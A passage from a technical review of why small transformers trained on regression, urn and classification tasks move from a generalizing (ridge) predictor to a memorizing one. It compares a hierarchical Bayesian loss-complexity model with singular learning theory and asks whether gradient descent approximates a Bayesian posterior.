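The loss gap $\Delta\ell$ is again the generalizing predictor's loss on the training distribution minus the memorizing predictor's. $C_{\text{mem}}$ and $C_{\text{gen}}$ are the complexities of the two predictors in bits. The first term is the evidence for memorizing, which grows during training. The second is a complexity penalty, which depends on M but not on time. The free parameters are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

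Wurgaft and colleagues call the model hierarchical because it applies Bayesian inference at two levels. Training shifts probability between the two predictors, and each predictor shifts probability between tasks as it processes a context.

The evidence term depends on the assumption that a network's loss falls as a power law, $L(N) \approx L(\infty) + A/N^{\alpha}$. An ideal Bayesian learner would make full use of every sample, so its evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. To allow for a less efficient learner, Wurgaft and colleagues add up the excess loss $A/n^{\alpha}$ over all steps, which gives a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$. They divide this total by a predictor's average loss to get an effective number of samples. The derivation is loose because the average loss is absorbed into a constant, $\gamma$, even though it differs between predictors and changes with M. The fit to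 data is a better reason than the derivation to accept the power law.

The penalty comes from a second assumption, that the prior probability of learning a predictor is proportional to $2^{-C^{\beta}}$. With $\beta = 1$, this is a standard prior from algorithmic information theory, in which each extra bit in the shortest program for a predictor halves its probability. The exponent $\beta$ allows for a difference between the length of a program and how hard it is for a transformer to implement.

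Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5, the penalty is 10 and $\gamma\Delta\ell$ is 0.1. The log-odds are then $0.1\sqrt{N} - 10$. The memorizing predictor's weight is 0.7% at step 2,500, 12% at step 6,400, 50% at step 10,000 and 88% at step 14,400. The network therefore moves gradually from one predictor to the other as evidence accumulates and the penalty stays fixed.

### Measuring complexity by compression

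An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute it in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it with file compression. For each predictor, they bundled the Python code with any data it needed, such as the table of training tasks. They removed comments and spare whitespace from the code and stored the tables as differences between successive numbers. They then compressed the result with each of four standard programs and used the smallest file size as their estimate.

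The generalizing predictor needs only a short piece of code, regardless of the number of tasks, M. The memorizing predictor also needs a table of task weights, which grows with M. If each weight takes 32 bits and barely compresses, a task in eight dimensions adds about 250 bits, and 64 tasks add about 16,000.

These file sizes are much larger than the Kolmogorov complexity of the tables. A computer normally draws random tasks using a short program and a starting number, which are enough to rebuild the whole table. General-purpose compressors cannot recover the program and starting number from the table, and a transformer presumably can't either. The compressed size is therefore a more plausible measure of what a transformer has to store than the Kolmogorov complexity it is meant to approximate.

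### Testing the fit

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings:

- **Linear regression**, with tasks of 8, 12 or 16 dimensions.
- **Balls and urns**, where each task is an urn with its own proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts the next draw. The generalizing predictor counts the draws of each type so far and adds one to each count. The memorizing predictor compares the draws with the M urns from training.
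- **Classification**, where the context contains noisy items with labels, followed by another noisy copy of one of the items. The generalizing predictor copies the label of the best match in the context. The memorizing predictor ignores the context and matches the item against a stored list.

Researchers trained small transformers with a width of 64 and varied the context length, the task dimension and the width of the feedforward layers. For each combination, they mapped how behaviour changed with training time and the number of tasks, M, using 11 runs with M from 4 to 4,096. The 72 maps took nearly 800 runs. The researchers fitted the three free parameters separately for each map on 80% of its grid of training times and task numbers, and used the other 20% as a check.

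To place a network between the two predictors, they used a measure called relative distance:

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(f, f_{\text{gen}}) - d(f, f_{\text{mem}})}{d(f_{\text{gen}}, f_{\text{mem}})}\right).$$

Here $d$ is a distance between predictions, based on squared error in regression and on a divergence between probability distributions in the other settings. A relative distance of 0 means the network matches the generalizing predictor, and 1 means it matches the memorizing predictor. Relative distance does not measure how far the network is from both predictors. Early in training, for example, a regression network that always predicts zero resembles neither predictor, and the formula can give values below 0 or above 1, which Wurgaft and colleagues clip to 0 or 1.

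They applied the model only after a mixture of the two predictors began to describe the network well. At larger M, the model initially gives the simpler predictor most of the weight, so applying it from the start of training would imply that an untrained network already generalizes.

| Setting | Match with the transformer's outputs | Correlation of $p$ with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Mean R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
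| Classification | Mean agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | Mean rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

This is a close fit given that it uses only three parameters. An earlier method fitted a separate mixture weight for every combination of training time and number of tasks. It would have needed more than 900 parameters for many of these maps, and it could not make predictions for conditions outside the fit.

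The regression figures are a somewhat weaker test of the model than they appear. With a long context, ridge and the memorizing predictor give nearly the same answer on training tasks, so almost any mixture of them would match a trained network at those positions. The correlation with relative distance avoids this problem, and Wurgaft and colleagues stress that they did not fit the model to relative distance. But the two tests are closely related, because if the distance is squared error, relative distance is exactly the mixture weight that best matches the network's outputs. A model fitted to the outputs should therefore reproduce it. The model's main achievement is that one formula with three parameters gives the right weight across 11 values of M and all of later training.

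All of these comparisons use sequences from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues list applying the model to new tasks as future work, although transient ridge is most visible in the loss on new tasks.

### The time of transience

The memorizing predictor overtakes the generalizing one when the log-odds are zero. Setting $\eta$ to zero and solving for $N$ gives the time of transience:

$$N^*(M) = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(C_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - C_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta\ell(M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

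More tasks raise the penalty in the numerator and shrink the loss gap in the denominator. The exponent is greater than 1, so it magnifies both effects. In the example above, if quadrupling the number of tasks doubles the penalty and halves the loss gap, the fraction quadruples and the time of transience rises sixteenfold, from 10,000 to 160,000 steps.

The formula therefore predicts that the time of transience grows faster than linearly with M. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this in the balls-and-urns setting. They trained for 100,000 steps with up to 128 tasks. For 256 and 512 tasks, they trained for 2 million and 10 million steps, using a learning rate that fell over time. The observed times grew faster than linearly and mostly followed the predicted curve, though the last two came later than predicted.

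This is stronger evidence than the fit to the maps because the long runs extend well beyond the usual training time. But it does not establish that regression has the same growth rate. Measured in training steps, Carroll and colleagues' critical times rose slightly more slowly than M, but their rising learning rate distorts that comparison. The critical time is also a different event.

#### Why the critical time comes first

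The critical time marks the lowest loss on new tasks, whereas at the time of transience the network is equally far from both predictors on training tasks. If the network were an exact mixture with the same weight $p$ on new tasks, its expected loss there would be

$$\text{loss of ridge} + p^2 \times \text{(extra loss of the memorizing predictor)},$$

because ridge is the best predictor for new tasks. At the time of transience, $p$ is one half, so the loss on new tasks has already risen a quarter of the way from the level of ridge to that of the memorizing predictor. The minimum must have come earlier.

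When the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss, the formula's log-odds only rise, and so does the predicted loss on new tasks, so the formula does not predict the minimum. The loss falls before the critical time, while the network is still learning to do regression, and a mixture of two finished predictors does not include that process. The critical time comes when this general improvement no longer outweighs the growing weight on memorizing. Testing the formula on Carroll and colleagues' runs would require the relative distance at each checkpoint rather than the table of critical times.

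### What the fitted parameters do

Wurgaft and colleagues removed the parameters from the formula one at a time, and the fit got worse each time. Without $\alpha$, evidence grows in proportion to training time and the model memorizes much too quickly. Without $\beta$, the penalty for complexity is much too severe, and the change from one predictor to the other is too sharp.

A rough calculation suggests that a literal compressor would switch from ridge to memorizing far earlier than the network does. At 32 bits per weight, a table of 64 tasks takes about 11,000 nats (natural-log units) to store. With this many tasks in Carroll and colleagues' setting, the memorizing predictor shortens the encoding by at least about 70 nats per sequence compared with ridge. The total reduction would exceed the size of the table after fewer than 200 sequences, within the first training step. The free energy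 formula also predicts the switch far too early if every sequence counts fully, so any formula of this type has to discount the evidence heavily.

The exponent $\beta$ controls how gradual the change is. With the example's penalty of 10 and $\alpha$ of 0.5, the weight on memorizing goes from 12% to 88% between 0.64 and 1.44 times the time of transience. With a penalty of 10,000, the same change would take less than 0.1% of the time of transience. Transformers change gradually, so the fit needs a small penalty.

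Networks with wider feedforward layers memorize more, and the fitted $\beta$ falls exponentially with the width. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger networks penalize complexity less, which agrees with the finding that larger regression transformers leave the ridge solution at higher M. But the formula describes the effect of size without explaining it, since $\beta$ must be refitted for each width.

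### Comparison with the free energy formula

The free energy formula from singular learning theory gives log-odds of a similar form. After $n$ samples, the log-odds in favour of memorizing are $\Delta\ell\,n - \Delta\lambda\log n$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the LLC gap.

| | Free energy formula | Wurgaft and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for memorizing | Grows in proportion to $n$ | Grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, more slowly than training time |
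| Cost of complexity | Grows as $\log n$ | Stays fixed during training |
| Measure of complexity | LLC of a solution in a particular network | Compressed size of an ideal predictor, raised to a fitted power |
| What the odds compare | Regions of parameter space | Two predictors, whose outputs the model then mixes |

Both formulas favour ridge at first and memorizing later, and both delay the change as M rises. They disagree about why complexity is costly.

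Urdshals and colleagues explain the logarithm in terms of sending data as a message. The sender first transmits a network's parameters, then encodes the data using that network's predictions. Rounding the parameters shortens the first part but slightly lengthens the encoding of every sample in the second. These increases add up with more data, so the sender needs more precise parameters. The best tolerance, measured as extra loss per sample, shrinks as $1/n$. They prove that, when the network can reproduce the data distribution exactly, such a code has excess length $\lambda \log n$ to leading order. With an LLC of 20, each doubling of the data adds 20 bits.

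Wurgaft and colleagues' penalty stays fixed because their table stores every task at full precision from the start. If the table stored tasks only as precisely as the data justified, its size would also grow with $\log n$. In the simplest case, where each task weight corresponds to one ordinary parameter, 64 tasks in eight dimensions would add 256 to the LLC.

Their derivation also assigns a fixed prior probability to the set of parameters that implement a predictor exactly. In a continuous parameter space, such a set usually has no volume, just as the curve $ab = 6$ has no area in the two-parameter network. The free energy formula avoids this problem by counting all parameters within a tolerance, and the shrinking tolerance produces the logarithm.

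#### Measurements that could separate them

The evidence terms in the two formulas are fairly easy to distinguish by plotting the log-odds of relative distance, $\log\big(d_{\text{rel}}/(1-d_{\text{rel}})\big)$, against training time. The slope falls as training continues under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, but rises towards a constant under the free energy formula. Wurgaft and colleagues' results favour a falling slope, since their fit fails without $\alpha$.

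That does not settle whether the complexity penalty is fixed. One could keep the logarithm in the free energy formula and replace $n$ with an effective number of samples that grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$. Around the crossover, this version would look almost the same as one with a fixed penalty. In the earlier example with a crossover near 19,800 samples, the slope there is already 90% of its final value. The two versions differ most much earlier, when a logarithmic penalty makes the preference for ridge grow and a fixed penalty does not. But the outputs at that stage are almost pure ridge in either case, so relative distance would be nearly the same in both.

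A more informative experiment would change one measure of complexity without changing the loss gap. For example, rounding every task weight to one decimal place before training would shrink a table of 32-bit numbers to about a sixth of its compressed size while hardly changing the tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts that the network would then memorize earlier. If the time of transience stayed the same, compressed size would be the wrong measure, and LLC estimates for the same networks would show whether the LLC is a better one.

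Turnbull and Simon have already run such an experiment, training transformers on different sets of 256 tasks. The networks memorized later when the set's fourth-order statistics were closer to those of a Gaussian. A table of 256 tasks takes up about the same space for each set, so its size is unlikely to explain the delay. The formula could explain it only if the loss gap differed enough between sets.

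### Two imperfect measures of complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues criticize the LLC account as only qualitative, because the LLC depends on the architecture and so is undefined for an ideal predictor. For the same reason, the LLC gap is still unknown at high M, where no run ended at the memorizing predictor. Compression gives a complexity value for both predictors at every M, which allowed them to predict transformer outputs and transition times.

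The formula also makes some wrong predictions because it ignores the architecture. In three classification conditions with 16-dimensional items, the transformers were close to the memorizing predictor when there were few tasks. The formula did not predict this, because the memorizing and generalizing predictors had similar losses and their code compressed to about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in these conditions only. The formula then fit well, although it still gave memorizing too little weight for some small numbers of tasks.

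The correction in effect assumes that copying a label from the context is harder for a transformer than the code length suggests. The compressors don't count the complexity of any operation in the programming library, though some may be much harder for a transformer than others. The LLC can in principle reflect such differences. In Carroll and colleagues' regression runs, the LLC was lower for memorizing networks than for ridge when M was small, without any adjustment for that case.

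Wurgaft and colleagues call the assumed relation between a predictor's program length and its complexity for a transformer a crucial limitation, and suggest replacing program length with an architecture-dependent measure such as the LLC. The compression method of Urdshals and colleagues also provides such a measure, because it assigns short codes to solutions that occupy a large volume in a given network's parameter space. Using either measure would require a network that implements the memorizing predictor at high M, perhaps one trained directly to imitate it.

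Turnbull and Simon object to the approach more generally. Their own theory derives transience from the order in which a simpler learner picks up parts of the memorizing predictor, and they contrast it with accounts that fit curves to training runs. Wurgaft and colleagues do assume that the network mixes two finished predictors. Their fit shows that loss and complexity are enough to determine the mixture weight, but not how gradient descent produces it.

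### Occam's razor in the training objective

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) examines whether the training objective itself favors simplicity. It starts from prequential coding, which compresses a sequence by encoding each item with the predictions of a model that has learned from the items before it. An item to which the model gives probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits to encode. The total code length equals the sum of next-item losses that a transformer minimizes in training. Converting squared error to log likelihood extends this to the regression task.

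A learner that finds the pattern after a few examples has low loss on the rest of the sequence. Simple patterns generally take fewer examples to find, so Elmoznino and colleagues argue that training on this loss produces a network that fits simple and accurate models to its context. Wurgaft and colleagues cite this argument as another way to derive a tradeoff between loss and complexity.

However, this simplicity belongs to the model that the network infers from a context, such as an estimate of the regression weights, whereas ridge and the memorizing predictor are different learners. The memorizing predictor has lower training loss, so it gives the shorter code for the training sequences on average. Ridge can give a shorter total code only if the description of the learner is also counted. Elmoznino and colleagues recognize that their argument requires this description to be short, and they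 rely on training across many datasets to prevent memorization. With a fixed set of M tasks, that safeguard is weak when M is small. The training loss does not penalize complex learners, so a preference for ridge has to come from the network's architecture or from how gradient descent trains it.

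## Why ridge persists when there are many tasks

Transformers trained on enough tasks approach ridge and stay there, from 362 tasks upwards in the runs by Carroll and colleagues. This is not what the loss-complexity tradeoff predicts. If a network can implement the memorizing predictor, the Bayesian posterior should eventually favour it, however many tasks there are, because the loss term outgrows the complexity term.

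A finite run cannot refute a claim about what happens eventually, and Carroll and colleagues did expect ridge to outlast an ordinary run at high M. The difficulty is how few tasks are enough to keep the network near ridge. If each stored task weight counts as one ordinary parameter, memorizing 362 tasks adds about 1,450 to the LLC. With a loss gap of at least 0.09 per sequence, the formula then predicts a switch within 200,000 sequences, or about 200 training steps, but the network was still near ridge after 150,000 steps.

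Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations without settling on one. The network may have too little capacity to memorize so many tasks, or it may not train for long enough to do so. Partway through training, it may lose the ability to change. Or gradient training may differ from Bayesian updating in a way that makes ridge persist.

### Capacity

A network that can only approximate the memorizing predictor will leave ridge only if the approximation has a lower training loss than ridge does. Beyond some number of tasks M, no parameter setting achieves this. Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention, a simplified transformer common in theoretical work, cannot express the memorizing predictor at all, so it never shows the transition.

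Carroll and colleagues' smaller networks have slightly lower thresholds, which gives this explanation some support, but the effect is surprisingly small. Cutting the width from 512 to 128 removes about 94% of the parameters and barely changes the threshold. Storage is also unlikely to be the limit, since 362 tasks contain only 2,896 weights and the main network has 2.65 million parameters. Panwar and colleagues' eight-layer network, with 1.6 million parameters by a rough count, still moved away from ridge at 2,048 tasks.

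A two-layer network may instead lack the depth to use the tasks it stores, because it has to compare every task with the context and then average the tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that extra width or depth raised the threshold of their four-layer network, while extra width did not change the threshold of their eight-layer one. They suggest that capacity limits only the smaller network. Even there, a weaker complexity penalty could also explain the effect of size. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a weaker penalty to wider networks, which would make larger networks memorize sooner even if smaller ones could also memorize the tasks.

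The best evidence for a capacity limit comes from a different task. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from M fixed Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. At intermediate M, the network first estimates the transition probabilities from the context, which works for any chain. Later in training, it identifies which training chain produced the sequence and uses that chain's stored probabilities.

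For each M, they timed the interval between the start of generalization and the point where the training loss fell below that of the best generalizing predictor. A network can't cross that line without memorizing something about its training chains. The interval grew roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(M^* - M)^2}, \qquad M^* \approx 7{,}000.$$

Leaving aside a linear correction in the fit, the interval is 36 times as long at 6,000 chains as at 1,000, and it becomes infinite at 7,000. Extrapolating the fraction of chains that the network memorizes to zero gives a similar limit of about 5,000. Gibson and colleagues also built a simplified model of the memorizing mechanism. Removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a recognized chain into predictions cut the limit tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that encodes the context made little difference.

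Both estimates of the limit are extrapolations, and Gibson and colleagues note that the loss keeps declining slowly at high M, so the network might still memorize with more training. The result is also a poor guide to a threshold as low as 362 tasks. Seven thousand ten-state chains have 630,000 free probabilities, over 200 times as many numbers as 362 regression tasks, and the Markov network is only an eighth as wide as Carroll and colleagues' main network.

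### Training time

In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, a threshold in the number of tasks, M, appears only because training stops. The time of transience tends to infinity as the loss gap shrinks to zero, so a run of any fixed length will end near ridge if M is large enough. In the balls-and-urns setting, the switch with 512 tasks appeared only in a run a hundred times as long as usual.

Carroll and colleagues object that if too little training time were the problem, the critical time should approach the end of the run as M nears the threshold. Instead, it falls at step 29,700 for 256 tasks and step 28,300 for 362, about a fifth of the way through. This objection is weaker than it looks because the critical time is a poor guide to how long a departure takes. With 256 tasks, the network was still between the two predictors 120,000 steps later, and the figure for 362 tasks may reflect only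 a fluctuation.

The two-million-step runs by Raventós and colleagues are better evidence against this explanation. If their power law for the step at which a network is closest to ridge had held at higher M, networks above the threshold would have turned away from ridge before these runs ended, but they didn't. However, if the time needed to turn away grows much faster at high M, as it did in the balls-and-urns task, even two million steps may be too few.

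### Moving towards both predictors at once

Wurgaft and colleagues deny that networks above the threshold settle at ridge. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network still generalized after 100,000 steps and was still getting closer to ridge. But it was approaching the memorizing predictor faster, so its relative distance from ridge kept rising. They say this refutes Raventós and colleagues, who had found that more training brings such networks closer to ridge.

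Both observations can be true, because a network can make errors that have nothing to do with the choice between the two predictors. Let p be how far the network has moved along the line from ridge to the memorizing predictor, and let q be its squared distance from that line. If the squared distance between the predictors is 1, then

$$\text{distance to ridge} = p^2 + q, \qquad \text{distance to memorizing} = (1-p)^2 + q,$$

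where both distances are squared, and the relative distance is exactly p.

Suppose that p rises from 0.05 to 0.15 while q falls from 0.30 to 0.18. The distance to ridge drops from about 0.30 to 0.20, and the distance to the memorizing predictor drops from about 1.20 to 0.90. The network has moved closer to ridge even though its relative distance, p, has tripled. When p is small, p² is much smaller, so the first moves towards memorizing add little to the distance to ridge. That distance starts to rise only when p² grows faster than q shrinks.

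So a falling distance to ridge does not show that memorization has stopped, and Wurgaft and colleagues are right to question that inference. Their runs don't refute the original finding, though. Raventós and colleagues put the threshold at about 2,900 tasks even in their smaller network, which has the same width as Wurgaft and colleagues' networks. At 256 and 512 tasks, that network also approached ridge first and left it later. It saw 256 million sequences in a standard run, compared with 12.8 million in Wurgaft and colleagues' runs, which may simply have ended during the approach. (The noise level and context length also differ, so the thresholds need not coincide.)

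Wurgaft and colleagues expect all these networks to eventually turn away from ridge, but this extrapolates beyond their runs and holds only if p keeps rising. Measuring the relative distance in long runs with well over 2,900 tasks would test the original claim more fairly.

### Plateaus and learning-rate annealing

In some runs p does stop rising. When Wurgaft and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, the relative distance followed the S-shaped curve that their formula predicts but often levelled off early, most clearly with 256 tasks. According to the formula, it should rise to 1 whenever the memorizing predictor has the lower loss.

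They suggest that the constant learning rate is responsible, based on a rough analogy with Gibbs sampling, a random search method. A Gibbs sampler is much more likely to end at the best solution if its temperature, which controls the randomness, falls slowly. A constant learning rate similarly keeps gradient descent noisy. They therefore tried annealing the learning rate, lowering it during training in proportion to one over the square root of the step number.

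Annealing brought some runs closer to the predicted curve in both regression and balls and urns, meaning that it made the networks memorize more completely. But in regression the effect appeared with 500 warm-up steps and largely vanished with 5,000, and longer training could bring the plateau back. The learning-rate schedule may be part of the reason. Under inverse-square-root decay, a run that is a hundred times longer accumulates only about ten times as much learning rate, so late training changes the network very slowly.

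Carroll and colleagues held the learning rate constant for the last 100,000 steps. Their runs with 182 and 256 tasks, which ended between the two predictors, may have reached plateaus of this kind. But a constant rate can't fully explain the threshold, because Raventós and colleagues lowered their learning rate to zero and still found a threshold.

### Losing the ability to change

Carroll and colleagues also suggest that the tradeoff may govern only an early period of training. That period might end with the general fall in the LLC, after which a network still near ridge could no longer learn the memorizing solution.

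The two-parameter network that outputs abx shows how this could happen. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so when a and b are both close to zero, both change slowly. A normalization weight and the weights that multiply its output form the same kind of product. But training slows in this way only when both factors are small, and without weight decay nothing directly shrinks the weights that multiply the output. The Adam optimizer also rescales small gradients, which should make it easier for both factors to grow again.

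The only evidence for this explanation is that, in runs from a single seed, the fall roughly coincides with the critical times near the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues' runs with 256 and 512 tasks show that a network can keep moving towards memorization long after it has learned to generalize. But those runs also plateau, as we would expect if the network gradually lost flexibility.

### Gradient training without a Bayesian rule

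Gradient descent depends only on the slope at the current parameters, whereas a posterior weights regions of parameter space however far apart they are. Training could therefore stay near ridge even when a more accurate solution exists elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues call this possibility "non-Bayesian pre-training".

Gibson and colleagues show that the speed of learning alone can move a boundary between memorizing and generalizing. They slowed the growth of the generalizing mechanism by rescaling part of its gradient, leaving the network's architecture unchanged. This roughly doubled the number of chains needed before the network generalized at all, which is normally about 94. A posterior does not depend on how fast each parameter learns, so a change in the posterior cannot explain this shift. But this is the lower boundary, where generalization first appears. They attribute the upper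 boundary, where generalization becomes permanent, mainly to capacity.

As it stands, this explanation can account for anything the other three don't, because it doesn't specify which rule gradient training follows instead. Any such rule would have to depend on more than the number of tasks M, since Turnbull and Simon delayed memorization by changing the task statistics while holding M fixed.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

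Carroll and colleagues' run with 512 tasks would be a good one to test first, because it ends near ridge and the tasks should be easy to store. Researchers could copy the final network and train the copy directly on the memorizing predictor's outputs. If training from several different starting weights never achieves a lower training loss than ridge, capacity is the likely explanation.

If a copy succeeds, researchers could estimate its LLC and compare it with that of the ridge network on the same 512 tasks. They could also average the two networks' parameters and measure the training loss at the midpoint. Raventós and colleagues used this test to show that networks trained on more than about 8,000 tasks lie in the same low-loss basin as one trained on unlimited tasks. A high loss at the midpoint would suggest a barrier between ridge and the memorizing solution, although a curved path might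 still avoid it.

Meanwhile, the original run should continue for 10 to 100 times as long, with both constant and falling learning rates. If the training loss drops below ridge's, which would be the clearest sign of memorization, the original run was too short. Repeating this at several values of M would show whether the delay before memorization grows steadily, as Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts, or becomes infinite at some finite M, as a capacity limit would imply.

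Researchers could test whether the network loses flexibility by training checkpoints from before and after the fall in the LLC further, each on only 64 of the 512 tasks. A network that can still change should soon memorize those tasks. If the later checkpoints take much longer than the earlier ones or fail to memorize the tasks, the network has become less flexible.

The remaining possibility is that the network can represent the memorizing solution and can still change, but stays near ridge however long it trains. We could then use the measured losses and LLCs to infer which solution the posterior favours after that many sequences. If it favours memorizing by a wide margin, gradient training does not follow the Bayesian rule.

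## Whether gradient training follows the Bayesian rule

The free energy formula describes a probability distribution over all parameter settings, whereas gradient descent moves a single setting. For the formula to apply to training, some quantity has to take the place of the sample size n and grow during the run. Training also has to be able to move from the ridge solution to the memorizing one in the time available. Its noise has to bias it towards regions with a large volume of good parameters, because the LLC measures that volume.

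### Three clocks

The sample size n is the number of samples a posterior is conditioned on, not a measure of time. The posteriors for 1,000 and 2,000 samples are different distributions, and changing n doesn't require parameters to move from one solution to another. Training steps count parameter updates. When training makes a single pass through fresh data, the number of samples the network has seen is a third count.

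Cullen and colleagues study grokking experiments, where the dataset is fixed and only the number of training steps increases. In the regression transformers, the numbers of steps and samples increase together, but each sequence contributes to only one step, through the gradient of the loss at the network's current parameters. In a posterior, the same sequence would change the weight of every parameter setting, and those weights would depend on all n sequences at once.

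A common approximation connects the two. If the steps are small and the gradient noise is about equal in all directions, gradient descent eventually samples parameters with probability density proportional to

$$e^{-N L(w)}, \qquad N \propto \frac{\text{batch size}}{\text{learning rate}},$$

where L is the loss. This is a tempered posterior, meaning that an effective sample size N replaces the true one. More steps bring the network closer to this distribution but do not raise N. A larger batch or a lower learning rate does.

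Carroll and colleagues' networks with 16 to 256 tasks passed their critical times while the learning rate was still rising, so by this approximation N was falling. A network that kept up with the tempered posterior would have shifted towards simpler solutions, but these networks started to memorize. The approximation is crude because the networks were trained with Adam and were far from any steady state. Still, they are easier to picture as slowly approaching some distribution than as following one while it changes.

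### A network whose solutions are known

Chen and colleagues' toy autoencoder allows a direct comparison of the Bayesian posterior with gradient training. Its posterior switched from a pentagon to a hexagon about where the formula predicted. They also trained the network by plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch at each step.

Each run used 1,000 samples in batches of 20 for 4,500 passes, or 225,000 steps. In the first experiment, 30 runs started near a square, a high-loss solution, to make transitions easier to see. About a quarter of them then moved from one known solution to another. In the second experiment, 400 runs started from samples of the posterior for n = 100. In both experiments, the loss stayed flat for long periods at values that matched the known solutions, and the estimated LLC rose when the loss dropped.

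Chen and colleagues propose the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis" that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior's preference between the two also switches at some sample size n. The free energy formula gives such a switch for six of the eight transitions they observed in training. The other two are inconclusive because the switch would come at a very small n, where small errors in the LLC or the constants determine whether there is a switch at all.

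The agreement in six out of eight is weaker than it seems. Training lowers the loss, so if the LLC also rises and the constants are similar, the formula always gives a switch at some n. The hypothesis does not require this n to match the dataset size, or either solution to have the highest posterior probability.

The order of the transitions is a stricter test. If training passes through solutions in the same order as the posterior, each transition should lower the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the one before. The observed sequences fit this prediction. When the network moves from a square to the pentagon, the loss falls by about 0.018 per unit of added LLC. In the next transition, the network starts to output a constant for the input that the pentagon ignores, and the loss falls by only about 0.005 per unit.

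However, the timing does not match. With Chen and colleagues' values, the posterior should put more weight on this modified pentagon than on the plain one only above about 1,600 samples. At 1,000 samples, the formula gives odds of about 30 to 1 for the plain pentagon, yet training on 1,000 samples moved to the modified one.

The clearest transition in the posterior, from the pentagon to the hexagon, also did not occur in any training run. At 1,000 samples the formula favours the hexagon by about 1,700 to 1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two regions may be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss, or that the move is possible but very unlikely at each step. Any of these could also keep a transformer near the ridge solution.

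Falling loss and rising complexity also do not require Bayesian behaviour. Chen and colleagues point to earlier work on deep linear networks, which pass near a series of saddle points and learn the strongest patterns in the data first, even without noise. Levine lists as an open problem whether some version of the LLC, redefined to make sense at saddles, rises steadily along that path. A proof would connect the order of learning to singular learning theory, but it would not show that the network samples from a posterior.

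### Diffusion towards a tempered posterior

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to derive the connection for the late stage of training. They compare SGD to a fluid spreading through porous ground, where narrow channels and dead ends slow it down. In open space, a randomly moving particle's typical distance from its start grows as the square root of time. They find that network weights usually spread more slowly late in training, and model the distance R after time t as

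$$R(t) \propto t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)}.$$

The LLC, λ, describes how much low-loss volume there is. The spectral dimension, $d_s$, describes how quickly training explores it. If training settles into a steady state, and the rate of diffusion D is about constant within a region, the probability density there is proportional to

$$e^{-\gamma L(w)/D},$$

where γ is the learning rate. This is again a tempered posterior, but D depends on how easily SGD moves through the region. Two regions with the same Bayesian weight can therefore attract different numbers of training runs.

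The measured distances fit power laws well, with an R² of 0.98 when three small, already trained language models were trained further. But this fit is little evidence about the role of the LLC, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate the spectral dimension from the slope of the same curve. Their prediction that $d_s$ is at most λ has the same problem, because it holds exactly when the distance grows no faster than the square root of time, whatever the value of the LLC.

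Their more direct test trained 500 small networks from different starting weights to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of SGD runs with its share of an approximate posterior from SGLD, the noisy gradient method also used to estimate the LLC. One cluster had a larger share of the SGD runs than of the posterior. After they corrected for accessibility, the two distributions nearly agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero means identical).

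The agreement is encouraging, but they chose a length scale in the correction by comparing how well different values fit. In their formula for D, a high LLC slows diffusion if this scale is above 1 and speeds it up if it is below 1. They describe the first case but used a value of 0.5, which gives the second. They also started the SGLD chains from solutions that SGD had found, so the test could not reveal solutions that the posterior favours but SGD never reaches.

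For transient ridge, the main difficulty is the assumption that D is constant, which in practice requires the LLC to be about the same throughout the region. Hennick and De Baerdemacker expect this not to hold during transitions. Their result could describe a network that has settled near either ridge or the memorizing solution, but not the move between them. The theory also leaves out adaptive optimizers such as Adam. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the LLC correlated strongly with how far the weights had moved under SGD, but not under Adam.

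### Drift among equally good solutions

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, asks what noise does once training has reached the lowest possible loss. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent in continuous time with equal random noise in every direction:

$$dX = -\beta\nabla V(X)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB.$$

Here V is the loss, with a minimum of zero, B is Brownian motion, and β is one over the learning rate. When β is large, the gradient keeps the parameters close to the set where the loss is zero, but they can still move along it.

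One case of Larsson's two-parameter example is the loss $V = x^4y^2$, which is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, the loss rises like $y^2$ near a point on the x-axis, so the LLC there is 1/2. Near a point on the y-axis, it rises like $x^4$, so the LLC is 1/4.

Suppose the process starts on the x-axis:

1. Noise pushes y away from zero and the slope pushes it back. The typical size of y is about $1/(x^2\sqrt{\beta})$, so the valley around the axis gets wider towards the crossing.
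2. These fluctuations are much faster than the movement of x, so x responds only to their average. The average of βV is 1/2, wherever x is.
3. The slope pushes x at a rate of $-4\beta x^3y^2$, which equals $-4\beta V/x$. On average this is $-2/x$.

Along the x-axis, the process therefore behaves like

$$dX = -\frac{2}{X}\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB.$$

The loss is zero everywhere on the x-axis, but x still drifts towards the crossing, and the pull gets stronger as x gets closer. When the process reaches the crossing, it leaves the x-axis for good and continues along the y-axis, where the LLC is lower. The pull back towards the crossing is only $-1/(2y)$ there, which is too weak to keep the process at the crossing.

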